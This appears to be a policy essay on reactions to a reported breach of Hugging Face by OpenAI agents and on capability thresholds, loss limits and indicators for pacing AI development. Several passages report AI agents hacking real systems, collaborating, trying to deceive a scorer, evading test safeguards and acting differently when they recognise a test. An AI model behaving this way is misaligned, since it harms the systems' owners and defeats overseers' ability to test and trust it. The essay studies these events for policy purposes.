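In response to the breach, which it called a "warning shot", OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and delayed the release of a model called Astra. These decisions cost the company money, but it could reverse them whenever it liked. By October people outside the company were using GPT-6 Astra, as AFP reported in "'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers" (October 2026).

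Within weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. The admission may have made these disclosures easier because neither company would be embarrassed alone, as Grace's account of partial alarms would predict.

On September 3, five American state lawmakers who had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California also wrote that agents hacking real companies should be "a warning shot to us all". In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading companies to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify. They turned to the companies because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. These lawmakers had already worked to regulate AI, so their statement is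 weak evidence that the incident changed anyone's mind.

Two other appeals could easily be mistaken for responses to the incident because of their timing. A group that included Nobel laureates announced its Rome Declaration on July 16, the day of Hugging Face's first disclosure, when even OpenAI did not know it was responsible. On July 29, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. This was only eight days after OpenAI's admission, and a statement with so many signatures had probably taken longer to prepare. It also concerned the speed of research rather than escaped agents.

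### Warnings from insiders

In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's "AISN #81" (September 2026) reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' "OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns..." (October 2026).

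Resigning means giving up a job, which makes it a more credible warning than signing a letter. But a resignation shows only that one person is worried, and others with the same information may disagree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, stayed at the company. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk.

On September 28, a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist, one of Anthropic's founders and the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton published another warning. Their paper said that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, noted that the paper came soon after Axios revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most had caused no known harm. The paper's main argument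 rests on how much research AI already does, so the incidents drew attention to the paper more than they supported its argument.

On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, urged people who care about safety to leave the leading companies, in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026). If the most worried employees follow his advice, fewer of the people who can see evidence of a takeoff will be inclined to report it. In "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release" (November 2026), Axios reported that many current employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

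### Orders, inquiries and statements

Governments responded more slowly to the Hugging Face incident than American leaders did to the crises of 1962 and 2008. Most of what governments did after the incident had no legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force | Connection to the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of August 24 | Alabama attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI | Compulsory | Direct subject of the investigation |
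| September 21 | Call by leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | None | Mentions incidents of this kind but names none |
| October 14 | US Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic | Compulsory | Concerns safety incidents in general |
| October 14 (date of first report) | EU AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Part of AI Act enforcement, though lawyers dispute the law's reach | One of two incidents behind the requests |
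| November 9 | Paris Call | None | Timing only |
| November 30 | British prime minister's speech | None on AI companies | Timing only |

Alabama's subpoena, which came about five weeks after OpenAI's admission, is the clearest case of the incident leading to a compulsory step. Axios reported that other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents. A subpoena requires a company to hand over information but doesn't change how it develops AI.

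The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had opened its investigation during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, connected the October subpoenas to several cases in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively. The agency was using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which lets it investigate whether a company misled customers about safety but is an awkward basis for deciding whether a company should train a more capable model. Separately, a group of states sued OpenAI on October 14, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

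A week before the subpoenas, the Trump administration announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix the causes. This could be the most useful measure of the autumn, since officials would no longer have to wait for companies to disclose incidents voluntarily. Curi traced the order to a different incident, in which Anthropic had used government systems in a way the administration considered "fraudulent". Curi cited no law that would make the order enforceable.

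European officials had a more suitable law. The AI Act had given the Commission enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August. The AI Office, which enforces these rules, asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), drawing on a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts such tests outside the act (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The exemption might cover models a company has not released, which may be the most worrying ones.

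In early December, more than four months after OpenAI's admission, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. It could open formal investigations that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The statements were broader in scope than the investigations, but none was binding. On September 21, leaders including the prime ministers of Norway, Canada and Australia and the German chancellor called for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also proposed an international institution that could convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cited systems that had recently evaded test safeguards and gained access to real-world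 systems, so the summer's incidents clearly contributed. The published list of signatories did not include the leaders of the United States or China. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) welcomed the call on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but wanted binding independent oversight.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's "AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth" (November 2026). The promise to share alerts is consistent with the lessons of the summer's incidents, but this does not show that those incidents caused it.

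On November 30 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human control. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes this view to his recent conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. The institute had briefed him in a letter the day before. It had previously found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and newer models were improving faster still, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

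Burnham also pointed to a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attack, though investigators had not finished their work. The speech therefore seems to have had several causes, including a trend in measurements, advice from a trusted institution and an attack on his own government. The letter may have mattered most, because only the measurements concerned the speed of progress.

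Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, ordered a review of government departments' cyber defenses and proposed an international agreement for 2027. None of these measures restricted AI companies. On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had delayed a training run, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that no incident had prompted the decision.

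### Eight conditions for a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who favor an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight conditions for a warning shot to lead to effective action. The event must be likely, timely, visceral, sudden, unexpected and attributed to AI, it must produce a backlash against AI development, and a suitable response must be ready. They applied most of these conditions to possible future events, such as an AI-caused pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure, and thought it quite plausible that no warning shot would bring an adequate response. The same conditions can be applied to a real case, the Hugging Face incident.

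An event that has already happened easily meets the first condition, that it be likely. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta also suggest that the breach was not a freak accident.

A timely event leaves enough time for an effective response. The breach was probably timely, since Chan and colleagues still thought in September that AI progress had not become self-sustaining. But the time needed depends on how quickly governments work. Four months of document requests would be tolerable in a gradual takeoff but perhaps disastrous in a rapid one.

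The breach was weakest as a visceral event, one that makes a strong impression. The agents obtained a limited amount of private data, nobody died, and few people outside the technology industry had reason to know what Hugging Face was. Visible disruption usually matters more to the public than technical sophistication. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the southeastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for gasoline. Earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid were more sophisticated but cut electricity for only a few hours, and most people outside the security community soon forgot them.

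The event was only partly sudden. The attack took a few days, but the public learned about it in pieces, and the most disturbing part came out after the first wave of attention had passed. The attacker's identity became public on July 21, the agents' collaboration was disclosed at a security conference on August 5, and the attempt to deceive the scorer became public on August 26.

Whether the breach was unexpected depends on the observer. OpenAI called it unprecedented, but people who worry about AI had predicted something like it for years, and others were used to hearing about hacked companies. Suppose two officials each think there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control. The first would have given such a breach a 40% chance if AI is that hard to control and 2% if it isn't. The second expected accidents in either case and would have said 80% and 60%. By Bayes' rule,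 the first official's estimate should rise to about 69% and the second's to only about 13%, so they can disagree after the same event without either being irrational.

The evidence of AI involvement was unusually strong. Hugging Face identified an AI agent within days, OpenAI then admitted that the agents were its own, and investigators could read their reasoning. People still disputed how much blame belonged to the models and how much to OpenAI, which had tested them without its usual safeguards. By contrast, Burnham had to infer AI's role in the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions from its speed and nature.

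The lawmakers wanted slower development, but others concluded that defenders needed better access to AI. While investigating the attack, Hugging Face had found that the safety filters of leading commercial models blocked its analysis, so it used an open-weight model on its own machines instead. Willison thought the episode was the strongest evidence yet that unequal access to models was harming security. OpenAI responded by giving Hugging Face access to its models with fewer restrictions. This was a sensible way to help a victim, but it widened the use of powerful AI rather than slowing its development.

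Only part of a response was ready. European officials had new powers, but their authority over research was uncertain, and American officials relied on consumer protection laws. Neither had a procedure for deciding whether a company should pause. The lawmakers' framework was still a proposal, and it depended on rival companies agreeing to it.

These conditions are a useful checklist, but nobody knows how much weight each deserves or whether an event must meet all of them. The demand for a backlash also reflects what its proponents want. Someone who, like Kapoor and colleagues, thinks society should mainly become more resilient could count better cyber defenses as a success.

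### The dispute over warning shots

People who predict a gradual takeoff generally expect many visible failures before any catastrophe, and the events of summer 2026 fit that quite well. Three leading companies found that their models had broken into real systems, and no one is known to have died as a result.

A failure can also change policy without killing anyone. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The accident caused no immediate deaths, but regulators stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year, and the industry set up an organization to inspect its own plants. The accident was more likely to prompt action than the Hugging Face breach, because the public already feared radiation, more than 100,000 people left their homes, and the United States had a regulator that could refuse a license.

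Skeptics reply that people will explain each warning away or grow used to warnings. In July OpenAI called its breach unprecedented. By late September, the two companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, and one more would have drawn little attention. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar process at NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals on earlier flights, but because the shuttles returned safely, they came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. OpenAI's staff may have made the same kind of judgment when they let the test continue on June 27.

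If companies train models not to attack during tests, incidents will become rarer whether or not the models have become safer. The newer Claude models are an early example of this problem, because they attacked less often but also suspected a test more often. A long period without incidents after a series of warnings could mean that the fixes worked, or that people had lost their best source of evidence.

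Some critics find the idea of a warning shot circular. In a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, defined a warning shot roughly as an event that makes many of the relevant people much more worried about AI. If the term is used this way, the prediction that warning shots will worry people is true by definition and gives no reason to expect that any particular accident will worry them.

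Defining a warning shot by what happened, rather than by how people reacted, removes the circularity. The Hugging Face breach was a warning shot because AI agents took dangerous actions that nobody had directed, and whom it persuaded is a separate question. A government that wanted incidents to trigger a review automatically would also have to define them by features it could check on the day, such as unauthorized access to an outside system, because it would not yet know how alarmed people would be.

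## Setting the trigger in advance

In September 1962 Kennedy said publicly which missiles he would not accept in Cuba, so his advisers could start from that commitment when the photographs arrived. Some researchers and AI companies want to prepare for an AI takeoff in a similar way, by agreeing now on a measurable level of AI capability and on what happens when AI reaches it. Then nobody would have to wait for an event that persuades everyone.

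### The parts of a threshold

American stock exchanges already use such a rule. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, the exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes. Regulators approved the rule in calmer times, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether the fall is serious. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

A threshold for AI would need the same parts:

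- a measure, such as pretraining loss or the share of research that AI does
- a level of that measure
- someone who takes the measurement and whom others believe
- an action that follows
- someone with the power to order the action, even if a company objects

An alarm can fail because one part is missing. WHO's emergency declaration of January 2020 did not require any action. OpenAI's loss curve was a measurement with no agreed trigger level. The stock exchanges have an easier task than AI regulators would, because a share index is public and exact, and a needless 15-minute halt does little harm.

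### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework that lists the capabilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it plans to take. All three cover AI that automates AI research.

| Framework | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", meaning at least twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research |
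| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman AI researcher, or a new generation of models in "1/5th the wall-clock time" of 2024, sustained for several months |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates, or AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI |

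These levels are far apart. A company whose progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speedup in OpenAI's "Critical" level. Google's word "substantially" lets the company decide the level.

The actions differ too. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for tighter security at "High". At "Critical", the company is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google's framework calls for stronger protection of the model and a review of the safety case before large-scale internal use. A safety case is a structured argument that the model is safe enough.

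### How Anthropic met its threshold

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists a new threshold for automated research among the recent changes to the company's policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the new threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect the doubled pace, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing research rather than faster growth in computing power.

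In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, thought METR's findings showed that it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

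On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that these statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

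Experts with access to the same internal data could therefore have dated the crossing anywhere from July to November. The company had also chosen a measure and a threshold before it had finished working out what to do when the threshold was crossed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in an October roadmap, the company said rules on deploying dangerous models might also need to address the pace of development, and promised a framework for this in January. Investors learned that the company had met the threshold, but no government had agreed beforehand to do anything about it.

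### Pachocki's common limits

A company's own threshold does not bind its competitors. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. He regards most AI techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text. On this view, a measure of how well a model predicts text would remain useful however much of the research AI was doing.

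Developers would cross each limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects models to become harder to audit and better at recognizing tests.

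GPT-4o's loss was about 0.90, and by METR's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.12 between February and November 2026. If it keeps falling at that rate, OpenAI could reach a limit of 0.70 within months.

Pachocki acknowledged that developers' loss figures are hard to compare, that loss does not correspond to particular dangerous abilities, that it misses progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go.

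Davidmanheim explains that loss per token is difficult to compare between companies because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models give the same 100-word passage the same probability, for a total loss of 91. If one model splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.51. The second model would seem to be far past the limit even though it predicts the text no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would solve this problem, provided everyone tested their models on the same text.

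### Kaplan's objections and alternative

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the ECI:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
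|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses, yet their scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater ability.

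Kaplan also worries that companies under such a limit might pretrain smaller models and rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. He shares Pachocki's concern about comparing companies' figures.

He would replace the single limit with three kinds of measurement: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the results.

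This would cover the gains that loss doesn't measure, but each replacement has its own weaknesses. Capability indices showed no break in early 2026, models increasingly recognize tests, and METR's estimate of research acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3. Someone would also have to decide what happens if only one measurement crosses its level.

The forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) reply in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a loss limit that misses part of AI progress is incomplete but not harmful. They support it as a first common standard that developers could extend. But they also think it plausible that further training could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, a takeoff could begin even if every company respected the limit.

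### Indicators of automated research

Loss and test scores show how good AI is, but an intelligence explosion also depends on how companies use it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators and recommend that companies, governments and outside researchers share the work of tracking them. Some indicators concern the amount of automation:

- how well AI performs on research tasks, including in randomized comparisons with people
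- how much faster staff think AI makes them
- how researchers divide their time
- how many researchers a company employs
- how it divides its computing power among different uses
- what share of its research spending goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labor

Others concern human oversight, such as how often AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, how many errors human reviewers miss, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process.

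No single indicator is reliable. Headcount could fall because a company was short of money, and staff can misjudge their own productivity. Combinations of indicators are more informative. If AI took over more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, the company's oversight would probably be falling further behind what it needed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

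Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a voluntary step in this direction. It covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report AI's share of research, the pace of algorithmic progress, what is slowing research down, how they decide to widen internal use of a model, and incidents involving internal systems. They suggest stronger requirements for the most advanced companies, possibly including auditors who work inside them, as American nuclear and banking regulators do.

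None of these indicators has an obvious point at which ordinary automation becomes dangerous. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson, Institute for Security and Technology) examines how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards.

Dario Amodei describes a spectrum of AI involvement in AI development. At one end, companies use AI to write data-filtering code and make chips run more efficiently, as they have for years. At the other, an AI would build its successor, which would build the next, without human intervention or understanding. A trigger defined as any AI contribution to research would have been met years ago, while one that required the complete absence of people might never be met, since a company could keep a few employees to approve work they no longer understood.

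### What the laws require on internal use

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments for this internal use to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months. But the law doesn't set a level of research automation at which a company must slow down.

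New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days. If research accelerated steadily without an accident, companies might never file an incident report in either state.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider when assessing risks. Companies that follow it also report how they use a model to develop other models, normally before they put that model on the market. A company could therefore keep a model for its own research without reporting on it.

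California's law also shows how a fixed level can become outdated. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Faisal, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less, including some that advanced the frontier. If his figures count every stage of training, as the law does, those models fall outside the definition. The law could still apply to Anthropic because of a larger model, but a regulator who watched only computing power would have missed much of the year's progress.

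### Choosing the level

A low level causes false alarms, and a high one causes delay. Suppose that regulators measure the pace of AI progress every three months, with the old pace counted as 1. Their measurements have random errors that follow a normal distribution. After onset, the true pace doubles every year, so it reaches a level *k* after this many months:

*t* = 12 × log₂ *k*

Suppose also that an effective response becomes impossible once the pace is four times the old one, which would be 24 months after onset. The table shows the chance of at least one false alarm during three years without a takeoff, for errors with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5:

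| Trigger level | False alarm, error of 0.25 | False alarm, error of 0.5 | Months from onset to the level | Months left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 87% | 99% | 4 | 20 |
| 1.5 times | 24% | 87% | 7 | 17 |
| 2 times | under 0.1% | 24% | 12 | 12 |
| 3 times | almost none | under 0.1% | 19 | 5 |

If a response takes nine months to arrange, a trigger at three times the old pace comes too late. With the smaller error, a trigger at twice the old pace works well. With the larger error, which is closer to the uncertainty in METR's estimate, regulators would have to accept about a one-in-four chance of a false alarm. Better measurements would let them act earlier without more false alarms. These figures depend on the assumed speed of takeoff and leave out the time needed to collect and analyze the data.

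A doubled pace may also be a later stage than it sounds. Cotra points out that overall progress comes partly from larger training runs, so if these grow no faster than before, better methods have to supply the whole increase. If methods normally account for two thirds of progress, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double:

(2 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 2.5

Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the desired speedup, or about sixfold in this example. Cotra allows for a fourfold to ninefold increase, then raises the estimate to about tenfold because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, though self-reports are weak evidence. The calculation is sensitive to its assumptions, but it suggests that people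 would be doing little of the work unaided by the time Anthropic's threshold was met.

Anthropic's policy partly avoids this delay by counting progress the company expects as well as progress it observes. A forecast gives more time but is easier to dispute or postpone.

Regulators could set several trigger levels, because a less disruptive precaution is worth taking on weaker evidence than a more disruptive one. They could require an outside audit at 1.5 times the old pace, temporarily ban the use of new models for research at twice the old pace, and halt some research at three times. WHO's emergency committee wanted an intermediate level of this kind in January 2020. The extra levels would help only if the early actions were useful in themselves. Otherwise, officials could order an audit and feel that they had dealt with the problem.

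### Gaming the measure

A company that wants to exceed a limit can try to manipulate the measurement instead of slowing down. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, in which a highly capable model never uses the letter Z. It would give zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its measured loss would be infinite, the worst possible score, despite its capability.

An auditor would catch this trick, but there are subtler ones. A company could train its model on data that made it worse at predicting the test text, or pretrain it on a task other than predicting the next token. It might have a good technical reason for doing so. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities appear. They expect auditors to notice egregious cheating, after which developers could amend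 the standard.

Another approach is to limit the resources that companies put into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an example company that cuts the share of its computing power it uses to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%, and logs every job its computers run. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined cheat could get around basic logs, but they think stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. This approach would avoid the problem of scoring intelligence, but auditors would have to decide which research counts as improving capabilities.

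### Competition and loosened thresholds

A company that stops alone may lose customers and researchers to one that continues, so a threshold it sets for itself is easy to loosen when it would require the company to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards were not ready. Kaplan told Time that a unilateral commitment made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

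Some revisions are justified, because a threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing, as the figure of 10²⁶ operations may have done. But the company with the most to gain from a revision is usually the one that decides whether to make it. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would make it harder for a company to escape a limit by revising it, though it would also slow down honest corrections.

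Common limits are meant to remove the disadvantage of stopping alone. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that companies had already agreed under the White House Accords to set safety standards, and said that discussing perplexity could further those goals. But as Larsen and colleagues note, Pachocki did not say who would judge whether a company had crossed a limit. Without a judge, each company would still have to trust its rivals.

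A limit can also create a risk even when everyone respects it. If companies keep discovering better methods but don't use them in large training runs, a thief or a company that breaks the agreement could later use the accumulated methods to make rapid progress. Larsen and colleagues reply that the benefit of the time gained may still outweigh the harm from the later jump, and that developers could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

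Governments could make a limit binding, but Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except one it favored.

### Secrecy inside companies

Much of the information that would show a company had crossed a threshold is also valuable to competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's report.

A well-defined threshold reduces the conflict, because an auditor can report that a company has crossed it without explaining the research behind the result. Amodei wants the law to require companies to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Confidential reporting to governments would serve a similar purpose, but the people receiving the reports would need the authority to act on them. The officers who handled decrypted Japanese messages in 1941 lacked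 that authority and could not share the messages with the commanders in Hawaii.

This solution works less well when the threshold requires judgment. If an auditor reports that AI has "probably" doubled a company's pace of research, outsiders will want to know the auditor's reasons, and the company may again say that they are secret. Auditors from several organizations, each free to publish a disagreement, would be more convincing than a single auditor the company chose.

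### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen the security around the model and improve its alignment. Lotz reported the announcement the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei wrote that the delay was not due to any safety or security incident, or to a credible concern that one had occurred (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

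The delay began in the same month that Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated research, but in that passage Amodei attributed the delay to a higher standard the company had recently adopted. On his account, the company acted without a trigger. Its leaders could delay their own training run without first persuading a legislature or a rival, and they could decide when to resume it.

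Anthropic had put off one large training run for six weeks while its other research continued. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Three days is about 7% of six weeks, though Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the delay.

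The same model supports a waiting period between finishing a new AI model and using it for AI research. Anthropic adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that applying it throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

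Lifland welcomed the waiting period but wanted a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.
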